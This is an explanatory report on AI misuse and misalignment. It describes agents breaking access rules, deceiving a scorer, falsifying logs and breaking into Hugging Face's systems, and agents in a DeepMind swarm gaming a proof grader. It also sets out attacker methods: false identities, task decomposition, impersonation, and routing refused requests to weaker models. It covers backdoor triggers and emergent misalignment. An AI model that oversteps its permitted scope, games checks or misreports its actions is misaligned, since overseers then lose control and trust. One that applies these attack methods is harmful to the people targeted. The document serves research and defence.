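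Pressure to finish the task also made agents more likely to run the script, independently of the other agents on the forum. Among agents that learned they were on their last attempt and would be replaced by another agent if they failed, 34 percent ran the script, compared with 19 percent of those that faced no such threat.

The models differed widely, which the averages don't show. GPT-6.1-Sol refused the swarm in all 50 of its trials, while DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM-5.3 accounted for much of the leaked material. TechRadar links the difference to price, because the cheaper models leaked more. But the models also differ in ability and training, and both DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM-5.3 are open-weight, so the cause can't be identified from only nine models.

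The news aggregator Head Topics' *AI Agents Breach Security Under Swarm Pressure in AE Studio Tests* adds that the providers' content filters cut short the trials of Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5.5. It also describes 49 runs in which the researchers did not mention the forum to the agent. The agent still opened it in 80 percent of these runs and signed up in 59 percent. It posted the token in three runs and ran the script in five. Agents can thus be drawn into harmful behaviour without being directed to the forum, though most of those that found it neither posted the token nor ran the script.

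The agents seldom volunteered what they had done. Of 43 that gave up the token, 8 told their users without being asked, but all 43 admitted it when questioned. For the script, 15 of 117 volunteered it and 109 admitted it. (Fifteen and 24 percent of 181 trials would be only about 27 and 43 cases, so these counts must include other runs.)

The security company Check Point isolated the effect of teammates more cleanly. In *AI agents fall for peer group pressure*, Laurmaa describes an agent on a finance team whose instructions barred it from a certain folder. Its report required a file from that folder, so the only proper course was to say it was blocked and ask for help. Before each step, the agent read a board with updates from ten teammates. Only the agent was a model, and the researchers had written the teammates' messages, so they could repeat each situation hundreds of times and change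 one thing at a time.

This is close to a direct test of the "domino effect" proposed in *Evil Geniuses*. In one set of runs, the teammates argued for breaking the rule or asked the agent to break it as a favour. In another, they first agreed to respect the rule, then later said they had reconsidered and opened the file. They gave no reasons and did not ask the agent to do the same.

| What the teammates did | Runs with a violation | Baseline in the same series |
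|---|---|---|
| Insisted that the rule no longer applied | 11% | 33% |
| Argued that breaking it cost less than waiting | 9% | 33% |
| Asked for a favour in return for earlier help | 17% | 33% |
| One teammate reversed | 48% | 33% |
| Four teammates reversed | 74% | 44% |
| Eight teammates reversed | 98% | 44% |

Arguments made the agent more likely to keep the rule. Persuasion between agents also failed in the TAMAS benchmark, but it succeeded for Hagendorff and colleagues' attackers, which could adapt to each reply over ten turns and were talking to other models. Reversals made the agent more likely to break the rule, and in the main series each additional reversal raised the violation rate by about 7 percentage points.

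Laurmaa compares this with Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, in which people went along with a majority that was plainly wrong. He also offers a less social interpretation, in which the agent inferred something about the rule from what its teammates did. A teammate who agrees with a rule and then changes course may have learned something new, while one who argues against the rule from the start is easier to recognise as applying pressure.

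In its few explanations, the agent cited an unverified message that the restriction had been lifted, which supports the same conclusion. Yet when teammates insisted that it had been lifted and claimed that several of them had already read the file, the violation rate fell. Reports that others have broken a rule do not seem to be enough, and the change of course appears to matter.

In more than 400 violations after at least one reversal, the agent never named a teammate as a reason, and about 90 percent of the time it gave no explanation. Teammates' influence is visible only when runs are compared. An investigator with only this agent's log would probably miss it, and would need the messages the agent had read beforehand.

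The size of the effect is uncertain. Check Point tested one model, which Laurmaa does not name. The researchers also adjusted the scenario until the agent broke the rule about half the time, and such an agent is probably easier to sway than one that nearly always keeps a rule. The company sells security products, and the article ends by recommending one that monitors agents from outside. It therefore has an interest in alarming results, although the finding that direct arguments backfired does little to help sell the product.

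In a follow-up, the researchers replaced the scripted messages with messages from agents that had actually broken the rule, which were just as influential. An attacker who can post to a shared board could therefore fake such reversals, but one real violation might also lead to another without an attacker. *Agent Smith* treats β as constant. If reversals add up as they did here, the chance of infection would instead rise with the number of agents already infected, and a group could follow a rule for a long time and then quickly abandon it.

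## Have criminals and states used these methods?

Criminals and state-linked groups have both used these methods. Developers describe cases in which attackers gave models roles, lied about who they were, split harmful work into parts and ran several agents at once. Most of this evidence comes from the companies whose models were misused. These companies can read the attackers' requests, but they also choose which cases to publish, and outsiders can rarely check the records.

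### The GTG-1002 campaign

The best-known case is an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company calls GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology corporations, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions but did not give an exact number or name the victims. Over ten days, the company banned the accounts it found, warned affected organisations and contacted the authorities.

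The attackers had built a program around Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing and running software. A human operator entered a target, and the program divided the work among several Claude agents, with tasks such as surveying the target's systems, testing stolen passwords and sorting data. The program recorded progress and carried results from one session to the next, so an attack could resume days later. Most of the tools were ordinary open-source software for security testing, and the attackers worked mainly on connecting them to Claude.

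People made the larger decisions. They chose the targets, approved the step from surveying a system to breaking into it, and decided which data to take. Anthropic also found signs that they later handed their access to other teams.

To get Claude to take part, the operators told it they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were testing their clients' defences. Anthropic calls this role-play and describes it as the key to the attack, though it was more precisely a false identity. The identity was well chosen because honest security testers do much of the same work with the same tools.

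The attackers also used decomposition. Each agent received a technical task that looked legitimate by itself, without the purpose of the whole.

It is hard to tell whether dividing up the tasks or the false identity did more to make Claude comply, because a real campaign, unlike a laboratory study, can't be repeated with one method removed. An agent that receives only a harmless-looking task should need little persuading. But some of the tasks don't look harmless, such as sorting stolen data by its value as intelligence, which a test of a client's defences would hardly require. Anthropic also describes Claude as part of the system that divided up the attacks, so at least one copy of the model may have had access to much of the plan. The false identity was probably more important in these cases.

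### How much of the work did Claude do?

Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work by itself. The company bases this estimate on the pace, volume and pattern of the requests, but does not publish the calculation.

Claude's share of the work depends a good deal on how it is measured. In one of Anthropic's two worked examples, Claude spent 1 to 4 hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and the operator spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing the results. In the other, Claude spent 2 to 6 hours extracting data, and the operator spent 5 to 20 minutes. Claude therefore accounted for between about 86 and 99 percent of the time spent on these stages. However, neither example includes the time it took to build the program, and the humans' share would be much larger if measured by important decisions.

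Claude often overstated its findings and occasionally made them up. It claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The operators had to check its results, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The 80 to 90 percent figure appears to include Claude's useless work.

If "a handful" means five, the group breached about one target in six. That rate is weak evidence of how much Claude helped, because nobody knows how many targets the group would have breached without it.

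### What outsiders could not check

Security specialists questioned the account within days. Dan Goodin collected some of their objections for Ars Technica in *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025). Dan Tentler, of the security company Phobos Group, doubted that attackers could get so much more out of these models than other users, who get refusals, flattery and invented answers. Kevin Beaumont, an independent researcher, said the attackers had invented nothing new.

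Critics also objected that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise. These are traces of an attack, such as internet addresses and file names, that other defenders can search for in their own records. Without them or the names of victims, outsiders could not confirm the intrusions, the attribution to China, or how much of the work Claude did.

Anthropic corrected one figure in its announcement. It had first written that the attack made thousands of requests per second, and changed this to thousands of requests, often several per second.

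Anthropic partly agrees with Beaumont, since it says that the attackers relied overwhelmingly on existing tools. The company claims that the novelty was in how much of an attack Claude could link together with little supervision. The false identity and the division of tasks partly answer Tentler's objection, since they explain why Claude refused less. They don't explain why it performed so well, although Anthropic also reports that its performance was uneven.

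The attribution of GTG-1002 remains hard to assess. Anthropic's September 2026 report refers to it as a "suspected" state-sponsored campaign, which is more cautious than the company's 2025 wording. The report also includes indicators of compromise for many newer cases, so outsiders have more evidence to examine in those cases than they had for GTG-1002.

### How MITRE catalogues the campaign

MITRE, an American non-profit, maintains a public catalogue of attackers' methods called ATT&CK. In its entry for the campaign, MITRE attributes the attacks to an actor with a "likely China nexus" and says the operators split them into separate tasks and set up personas to get around the model's safeguards. It also lists more than twenty techniques, such as scanning for weaknesses and using stolen passwords. The details closely follow Anthropic's account, so the entry is not independent confirmation.

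Almost everything on that list was familiar before language models. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) argue in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* that the catalogue leaves out what made the campaign dangerous, because it has no category for an agent that links the stages of an attack by itself. The three, who work at Anthropic, studied 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the attacker, the model's contribution and the actual or possible damage.

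GTG-1002 scored 100 and used 30 techniques, compared with a median of 16. Dozens of accounts with only medium scores also used about 30, which supports the argument that a list of techniques leaves something out. But the score reflects Anthropic's own judgement of the case, so it can't settle the dispute with the critics.

The campaign was unusual compared with the other accounts. About two thirds used Claude to develop malware, usually in preparation for an attack. Only 54 of the 832, or 6.5 percent, used it to move from one system to another inside a network they had broken into. Guru and colleagues also found that the share of accounts scoring medium or higher rose from about 33 percent in the first half of the period to 56 percent in the second. They attribute this partly to more work inside live networks, but say better detection may also have contributed.

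### The cases of 2026

By September 2026, smaller groups were working in a similar way. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) contains 44 case studies of activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They cover hacking, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, weapons, biology and the unauthorised copying of Claude's abilities into other models.

Roughly 13 to 16 of the 44 cases, or about a third, describe a role given to the model, a false identity or several agents. The count is a range because some cases are borderline, such as one with an instruction to write from "China's standpoint".

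The count is not an estimate of misuse in general, because Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases and says that they are not typical. Attackers may also have used roles that the company did not mention. The count does show that much serious misuse can be described without mentioning these methods. Many of the surveillance cases, for instance, consist largely of ordinary programming and translation for a harmful purpose.

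Groups of agents appear mostly in the hacking cases:

- **GTG-10007** was a group of Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates, who targeted roughly fifty organisations. A lead agent divided up the work and passed it to many others running in parallel. Thirteen more agents collected public material on a schedule, even when their owners were away.
- **GTG-50029** was a single French-speaking activist who used a group of agents against European political parties, media and think tanks. Of 42 organisations on the activist's list, at least 14 suffered a break-in.
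- **GTG-50014** was a set of criminals whom Anthropic links to the ShinyHunters extortion group. In one theft, agents did nearly all the work of taking login data that belonged to more than 40 companies, in about 34 hours.

Outside hacking, a weapons group in northern Yemen ran several copies of Claude at once to develop guidance software. One wrote code, another did research and a third reviewed the code. This resembles the division of labour in ChatDev, the simulated software company that *Evil Geniuses* attacked. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to find out why.

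More autonomy did not always mean more harm. Anthropic notes that people directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins. Even in highly automated operations, people chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them.

### Roles for better work, and roles that hide the harm

Many of the roles in the 2026 cases seem to have been meant to improve the model's work, whereas jailbreak studies usually treat a role as a way to get around refusals.

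A Chinese operation tried to recruit people in Syria who could report on Uyghur fighters there. The operator spoke no Arabic, so Claude wrote and translated the messages. The operator also had Claude play an Arabic-speaking expert who checked the messages for dialect, military vocabulary and psychology. In a separate case, someone drafting a proposal for an anti-torpedo weapon had Claude play a hostile reviewer, then used the criticism to improve the next draft. Neither role was a villain, and a student preparing an honest proposal might reasonably ask for a hostile reviewer.

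Claude declined several of the Syrian operation's worst requests, including help with covert interrogation, but it had already helped with much of the rest.

The largest use of roles was a fraud by a Chinese app studio that ran more than 20 dating apps. The studio told customers that everyone they met on the apps was human, but about three quarters of the profiles were characters played by Claude. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 of these characters talked with at least 25,000 people and sent about 2.36 million messages. The studio hired real people for video calls and other tasks Claude could not do.

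Claude stayed in character in nearly every exchange that Anthropic sampled. The system prompt looked like one for an ordinary companion app, and nothing in a conversation revealed how the studio made its money. In a few cases Claude identified the harm in its reasoning, including when a user disclosed a serious illness or acute distress, but it continued the role-play. In most of these conversations, unlike with a DAN prompt, the role was a normal one and the harm lay in what the studio had told its customers.

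### Ways around a refusal without a role

Some attackers got past refusals just by splitting a task into smaller requests. When an Iranian developer of surveillance malware openly asked Claude for malicious programs, Claude refused nine of ten requests. The safeguards worked less consistently when the developer broke the work into smaller pieces over later sessions. This matches the laboratory results, although Anthropic gives no refusal rate for the smaller requests.

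One research platform used a competitor's model with weaker safeguards for requests that Claude would refuse. The platform served virologists, some connected to military institutions, in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude. Its developer wrote an automated test that failed if certain biology requests reached Claude. The platform routinely combined models in this way, which Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt had warned about in 2024. Anthropic does not claim that the researchers intended harm, and the work could also have helped with vaccines.

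OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), a summary of its February 2026 findings, describes related behaviour by attackers, who used more than one model at different stages of their work. It emphasises more strongly their use of ordinary websites and social media accounts alongside AI. The case studies in the full report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), are mainly about scams and covert influence operations.

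False identities also work on Google's Gemini. Google observed attackers posing as security researchers, or as students in hacking competitions, to get information that Gemini would otherwise have withheld. The Chinese group APT31 used a role rather than a false identity. It told Gemini to act as a cybersecurity expert, according to Frontier Enterprise's *Chinese, Iranian hackers keep using AI to boost activities, says Google*.

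Google made more cautious claims than Anthropic about attackers' use of agents. In February 2026, it wrote that attackers were only beginning to show interest in building agents to develop malware and other tools. It had not yet seen state-backed hackers or influence operators gain abilities that fundamentally changed the threat. By May, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a move toward using AI on an "industrial scale". The companies' reports are hard to compare because each developer mostly sees misuse of its own models, and attackers may use different models for different jobs.

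### Influence operations

Influence operations are campaigns that try to shape public opinion, usually while hiding who is behind them. Researchers have forecast and simulated campaigns run by groups of agents. The real campaigns that developers have caught so far have been less autonomous than these.

In *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) forecast groups of agents that keep lasting identities, join online communities, coordinate in secret and constantly test which messages work. Such a swarm could make a fringe opinion look popular. The paper is a warning based on existing trends and does not document a swarm that has done all this.

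In *When Autonomy Goes Rogue*, Ren, Xie and colleagues (2025) simulated groups of malicious agents set to spread misinformation and commit fraud in online shopping. Some groups followed a central coordinator, while others organised themselves. The self-organised groups did more damage and changed their tactics when the simulated platform began to flag their content. Since the whole society was simulated, the result can't show how many real people such a group would persuade.

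The nine operations in Anthropic's 2026 report are evidence that these methods have been used. Anthropic rated eight of them on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far an operation's content spreads, from one (a single community on a single platform) to six.

| Operation | Main use of Claude | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Russian operation in the Central African Republic | News scripts and staff management for a radio station | 4 |
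| Iranian state propaganda bodies | Campaign plans, manuals and content | 3 |
| Fake news in Bangladesh | Batches of headlines and invented stories | 3 |
| Campaign linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates | Briefings, reports and testimony written for others | 3 |
| French advertising company | Articles for about 70 fake news sites | 2 |
| Election platform aimed at Malaysia | Software to run about 1,000 fake accounts | 2 |
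| Iranian opposition network | Impersonation, profiles of people and media content | 2 |
| Political posts in Kenya | Batches of 50 posts | 1 |

The French company's network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, but most of those that Anthropic examined drew little visible response. The operation with the highest rating had an FM radio station, which gave it access to an existing audience. Anthropic cautions that it often stops operations before they have built an audience and that it can no longer follow them directly once they go live. The low ratings are therefore weak evidence about what an undisturbed campaign could achieve.

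The Iranian opposition network came closest to the forecast. Its members used a shared agent platform with long-term memory, where they stored approved sources, forbidden words and ways to avoid detection. The agent could keep producing content without a person directing each session. In one case, an operator told Claude that it was now a particular real activist. Claude read about 8,400 of the man's posts to learn his style, then held live political conversations with his contacts, who apparently did not know they were talking to a machine.

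This role had a real victim, and it let a few operators keep up many personal conversations. But a committee of people still approved content, and the same instructions applied throughout the platform. In Ren and colleagues' terms, this was closer to central coordination than to self-organisation. Anthropic does not describe agents working out a strategy among themselves in any of the nine operations.

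### Meta's support assistant

The attackers in these cases directed their own agents. In a 2026 case at Meta, outsiders instead hijacked the company's agent and used it against its customers.

In March 2026, Meta introduced an AI support assistant that could help Instagram users with their accounts. In late May, hackers claimed that it would also help them take over other people's accounts. According to 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, they asked it to replace the email address on a target's account with their own, which let them reset the password. Cawley (2026), in *Hackers Gained Access to Instagram Accounts by Tricking Meta AI*, adds that they pretended to be locked-out owners.

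The first reports relied heavily on the hackers' own claims, but several prominent accounts were taken over at about the same time. They included the dormant Obama White House account and that of the Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force, both of which briefly displayed pro-Iranian images and messages (Krebs on Security, 2026). The total is less certain. Cawley puts it at tens of thousands of accounts, but the early reports name only a few.

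Meta acknowledged a problem and said on 1 June that it had fixed it. The next day, more users reported losing their accounts, and members of the hackers' channels said the method still worked, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*. However, the hackers could have taken those users' accounts before the fix.

The hackers used a false identity, as GTG-1002 had, but they did not need a group of agents or an elaborate role, and they probably did not have to overcome any safety training. The assistant mistakenly accepted a normal request from the wrong person, as the trading bot does when it obeys a stranger's post. Preventing this would probably have required a check outside the conversation of who owned the account.

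## What do these failures show about alignment?

Meta's assistant would have done nothing wrong if the hackers who took over Instagram accounts had been the real owners. It is harder to excuse a model that explains how to make a nerve agent because someone asked in Zulu. Researchers disagree about what a failure like that means. Some think the model never acquired the values its developers meant to teach. Others think that it has roughly the right values but people can trick it or push it into another character, or that it is simply obeying its user.

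These failures may show that a model lacks the intended values, or only that it can be tricked. The difference matters most when nobody is attacking, because a model that fails only when tricked is then safe, while one that lacks the intended values might still do harm.

### Missing values or weak defences

A forum post, *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default*, argues that jailbreaks are evidence that models lack the values their developers intended. It considers only blatant requests, such as a recipe for a nerve agent. A model can predict from its training data that people would disapprove of an answer. Developers did not reward such answers in training and have strong commercial reasons to prevent them. Yet over the years users have got answers by translating a request, putting it in the past tense or embedding it in a data file.

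A person who accepted a rule against helping with serious harm would apply it in any language. According to the post, the model instead learned a narrower rule, which matches the intended one on the training examples but differs elsewhere. This is a case of inner misalignment, in which training rewards the right behaviour but the model learns a different goal or rule.

The post disputes "alignment by default", the view that capable models acquire human values easily because their training text is full of them. The rule against helping people do serious harm is among the simplest and most common in that text, and developers have spent years reinforcing it. The post argues that if alignment by default worked for any rule, it should work for this one.

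Readers objected in the comments. One noted that many jailbreaks give the model a moral excuse to comply. For example, a user claims to be grieving and asks to hear the dangerous recipe their grandmother used to recite. If the story were true, the user would already know the recipe, so the answer would do no further harm. In this reader's view, the model has sound morals but is gullible. The reader added that a moral excuse would hardly work on a model without morals.

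That is a good argument, but the excuse could also work through its tone alone, as compassionate and fearful wording did for Panda and Rai. Automated searches also find jailbreaks that contain no excuse, only strings of apparent nonsense, which can't work by persuasion.

The same reader argued that only a character can be aligned or misaligned, because a language model can produce many characters with different aims. Asking whether the model is aligned would then be like asking whether the human race is left-handed. The post's author replied that safety depends on the model as a whole. If alignment were easy, developers should find it easy both to train a good character and to keep the model acting as that character, and jailbreaks are strong evidence that the second is hard.

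Obedience is a simpler explanation, and it fits what Wei and colleagues call "competing objectives". A model that complies with a harmful request has prioritized following instructions over refusing harm, and the harmful intention is the user's.

No proof settles what these failures show about alignment. One commenter read a theorem as showing that a long enough prompt can make almost any possible behaviour nearly certain, but he withdrew that reading after going back to the paper. Another pointed out that every password system also has an input that opens it, and that security depends on how hard that input is to find.

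The explanations do predict different things:

| Explanation | Observation that would support it |
|---|---|
| The model learned too narrow a rule | A new language or format is enough, with no false claim and no new role |
| Someone deceived the model | It refuses again once it learns the truth |
| The model switched to another character | Its answers to unrelated questions get worse too |
| The model is obeying its user | It does no harm when no user wants any |

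Different jailbreaks probably have different explanations. GPT-4's answers to encoded requests fit the first row, and Claude's work for GTG-1002, whose operators posed as security testers, mostly fits the second. But ordinary jailbreaks are a poor test of whether the model's values are at fault, because someone always wants the harm and has written a prompt to get it. It would be stronger evidence of faulty values if a model recognised a harm, had no false belief about it, and went ahead even though no user wanted it.

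### The Hugging Face incident

Something close to this happened in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI gave its account in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is an outside account by two employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from the non-profit Redwood Research. The three spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 records of individual agents, including their private reasoning.

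The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can attack software. Each agent had to break into a target program through one specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. The instructions prohibited any other route. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents in parallel and intended to keep them isolated from one another. It left out many of the safeguards in its public products to measure the models' full ability. About 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is public.

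Many of the tasks were impossible. ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40 percent of the target programs cannot be broken into through the specified weakness. OpenAI counted 198 of the 898 tasks that none of its models had ever solved, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another.

Agents that were stuck looked for ways to cheat, and some noticed traces of other agents at work. On 8 July, one of them posted a request for help where the others could read it. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted more than a thousand messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files.

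The agents soon found a shortcut to the correct flags. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed the scorer would also check how an agent had obtained its flag, so hundreds of them set out to deceive the scorer. One agent with a large budget became a coordinator and sent out hundreds of assignments, and other agents passed on parts of them. Some agents hoped that Hugging Face held records showing how the scorer worked.

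By 11 July the agents had left the environment OpenAI had permitted them to work in, and they broke into Hugging Face's systems. About 700 agents took part. They ran code on dozens of servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to a technical report by OpenAI.

The attack was unnecessary even for the agents' own goal. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how an agent got its flag, so the agents could have passed days earlier with the flags they already had.

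A large share of the agents stopped running early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not determine, and Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day. OpenAI's security alerts led to an investigation only on 19 July, when agents were attacking the company's own systems.

Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, describes an earlier case in which agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's left 18,000 posts on an obscure German wiki around mid-June. Their task allowed them to read the internet but not write to it, and they used the wiki to ask each other for answers.

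### Recognising harm and going ahead

The TAMAS agent suspected a request was malicious and carried it out anyway. The Hugging Face incident contains many more cases like this.

METR found in August that agents often described what they or others were doing as unintended, and it found no agent that thought the attack was part of the task. One agent wrote that the attack was outside the intended scope and added: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The first reports had made the agents look more innocent. OpenAI had said that they acted without malice, and Fortune (2026) had suggested in July that they might not even have thought of their work as cheating.

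The word "often" is based on samples of only 10 to 30 records. METR also had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. The model tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about, and METR could not rule out that it misled them on purpose. The quotations are solid evidence that some agents knew, but the share that knew is uncertain.

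Ethical doubts rarely changed what an agent did. One agent hesitated over an unauthorised action, then continued after another agent wrote "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. In another case, an agent realised that a stolen key would let it shut down or delete Hugging Face's machines. It held back from doing so but kept using other stolen credentials.

In the oddest case, an agent in a group that was breaking into other people's systems considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask politely for access. It first asked the other agents for their consent, and one of them vetoed the email as social engineering, which means getting access by manipulating people. The first agent obeyed the veto and did not send the email.

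The agents' behavior looks like the result of separate rules, some much stronger than others. A general concern for the people at Hugging Face would have ruled out the break-in long before the email. The episode somewhat supports the view that training produces narrower rules than developers intend, though one exchange can't show how 700 agents acquired their rules.

Hardly any agents considered telling a human. A scan of all the records found three to six that did, but none of them made a report. Some decided that reporting was not their job, and others saw no way to do it but did not look for one.

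Some agents refused. OpenAI quotes two that read the messages, called the activity unethical or clearly hacking, and left. METR reports that over 90 percent of 533 agents joined the attack, but all 533 had been on the board for at least four hours, so the figure excludes agents that read a few messages and left. The 700 attackers were at most a few percent of all the agents in the tests, most of which never used the board.

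Deception explains little of the agents' behavior, because nobody told them that Hugging Face had agreed to a test. Obedience explains slightly more: no user wanted the attack, but agents received requests from other agents, and one OpenAI researcher noted that training had taught them to collaborate in certain cases. They may have treated another agent's request as if it had a user's authority.

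The agents may also have had the right values but given them too little weight. In a commentary on the incident, Mynavi News suggests that safety was only one of several considerations, along with finishing the task, the time left and other agents' requests. On this reading, a model can identify a danger without being able to refuse reliably. Written reasoning that calls an action unethical shows that the model can classify the action correctly, but not how much that classification affects what it does next.

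OpenAI's account of the causes also complicates the forum post's argument, which assumes that the training signal is right, since nobody rewards a model for a nerve agent recipe. OpenAI found that complex cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that training then reinforced it. To that extent, the model learned what its developers had rewarded, and the reward was at fault. METR did not investigate how the behaviour arose, so this part of the explanation comes only from OpenAI.

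### Why it was not misuse

The break-in at Hugging Face was misalignment, because OpenAI's staff wanted the agents to attack only the target programs and no outsider had taken control of them.

People still contributed a good deal. OpenAI had given the agents hacking tasks, large budgets and fewer safeguards than its customers' agents have, which are much the same conditions someone planning misuse would want. But the OpenAI agents chose their own targets, whereas people chose GTG-1002's.

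The agents' methods also overlap with those of misuse. They divided the attack into "lanes", so many agents worked on only one part of it. Some described their harmful Hugging Face uploads in bland, dishonest terms, much as human attackers give themselves false identities. Dividing the work and hiding its purpose help get past obstacles, whether or not a person thought of these methods first.

Like Meta's assistant, the agents also had no reliable way to check who was giving orders. Anyone who could write to the message board could use any name, and one agent posted under another's name by accident. On 13 July some agents began signing their messages cryptographically. Before that, a human intruder who posted "GO" would have looked like any other member of the group, so the incident could have changed from misalignment to hijacking with little outward sign.

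Reports differ on how much the agents tried to deceive people. CBS News' *What is an "AI swarm"* says that they hid their tracks from human researchers. METR describes a large effort by the agents to falsify the records of their own actions, and it found some falsified entries in about 7 percent of the records it examined. But those entries were small and obvious tests, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the automated scorer. METR found only rare and weak signs of reasoning about how to escape human notice, mostly directed at Hugging Face. Fooling the scorer is a less alarming motive than hiding from OpenAI's staff, although the technique would also have worked for that.

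Misalignment can also occur in a single agent outside a laboratory. Anthropic (2026) describes an agent running on OpenClaw that offered code to a widely used software library. When the volunteer who maintains the library rejected the code, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind.

### Good conduct that depends on the role

Safety training seems to teach a model to behave well mainly when it acts as the assistant, and the model can lose much of this good conduct in other settings. After the incident, OpenAI built a test to measure how often the models involved try to compromise the surrounding systems while working on ExploitGym. It reports that the rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when a model ran in ChatGPT's usual software with ChatGPT's system prompt.

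The company does not give the rates themselves or say which change mattered. The system prompt may put the model more firmly in the role of the assistant, as Lu and colleagues' work on the assistant axis would suggest, or it may just contain clearer rules.

Even a large reduction in the share of agents that would attack the systems around them leaves some risk when there are many agents. If the new setting lowers that share from 5 percent to 0.05 percent, the expected number among 20,000 agents falls from 1,000 to 10. Those 10 still matter because the July message board began with a single agent.

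Training can also change the character itself, sometimes by accident. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not tell the user. The examples contained nothing about ethics or politics. Yet in ordinary conversation, the trained model's answers sometimes included claims that AIs should enslave humans, praise for tyrants or dangerous advice. It gave such answers about 20 percent of the time on a chosen set of open-ended questions, and less often on a wider set. The original GPT-4o gave almost none.

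The researchers then trained a model on a second set of examples, in which the assistant wrote the same insecure code but the user had asked for it for a computer security class. This model did not become broadly misaligned, so the difference must come from what the examples implied about the assistant. A malicious or careless assistant would write code that endangers users without telling them, and the first model seems to have learned to be that kind of assistant in general.

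Betley and colleagues also compared this model with one trained to comply with harmful requests. The model trained on insecure code still refused many harmful requests, but it gave more misaligned answers to innocent questions than the other model did. A refusal rate is therefore only a partial measure of a model's values, because a model can refuse harmful requests and still have taken on a bad character.

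In another version, the assistant wrote insecure code only when the user's message contained a trigger phrase. The resulting model behaved badly when the phrase was present but almost normally otherwise. An evaluator who did not know the phrase would probably have judged the model safe.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for the cause inside the model. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations into many separate features, some of which have a recognisable meaning. They compared GPT-4o's features before and after training on bad examples, and found that a "toxic persona" feature best predicted misalignment. In ordinary text, this feature is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it in the original model produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the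 misaligned models made them behave better. Anthropic found similar results in smaller models using persona vectors.

Training on a few hundred good examples was enough to restore good behaviour. This suggests that the bad training had changed which character the model played without erasing the good one. That is encouraging for anyone repairing a model, but it also means that a small amount of training can make a model's behaviour much better or much worse.

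These experiments fit the third row of the table well, since the bad behaviour spread to questions unrelated to code. The Hugging Face agents fit it less well. Neither account suggests that they became cruel in general, and they were considerate toward one another, warning newcomers about dangers, apologising for false alarms and leaving notes for their successors. They behaved more like loyal colleagues in a bad organisation than villains, so a search for a toxic character might have missed them.

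### Good agents in a failing group

Even a group of well-behaved agents may not be safe. The Hugging Face incident supports this only in part, because many of the agents involved were already willing to cheat before they interacted. But acting as a group did make matters worse. METR believes the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability could not have reached, even with much more time.

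Much of this came from behaviour that would be a virtue in a good team, and these agents would have done well on a test of helpfulness toward colleagues. Most shared their discoveries freely, and few tried to benefit from others' work without contributing. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances but would give the others information. Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to volunteer. One agent hesitated to throw away its remaining budget, then decided that fairness to the others required it.

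The agents were also influenced by what other agents did. One continued because its peers were "doing it". Similarly, the agent in Check Point's experiments broke a rule more often after its teammates had done so.

Google DeepMind's *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*, from September 2026, describes a group of AI agents that split over cheating. The researchers asked 100 Gemini 3.1 Pro agents to prove a set of 71 mathematical conjectures. The agents had a public board, private messages and a shared library where every accepted proof appeared automatically. The system prompt forbade cheating and warned that any submission containing an attempt to cheat would be rejected. The researchers wanted to study collaboration and had not planned to test honesty.

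In just under an hour, the agents solved 37 of the problems. Then one agent found a flaw in the program that graded the proofs. The flaw let it change the meaning of the symbols in a conjecture, so that a hard statement became trivially true while its text stayed the same. Other agents found these false proofs in the library and copied the method. Within half an hour, the group had false proofs for the other 34 problems.

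Clark gives the division of the agents:

| Group | Share | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiters | 9% | Cheated despite the rule |
| Converts | 5% | Hesitated, then cheated |
| Whistleblowers | 24% | Refused and objected |
| Unaware | 62% | Never noticed the flaw |

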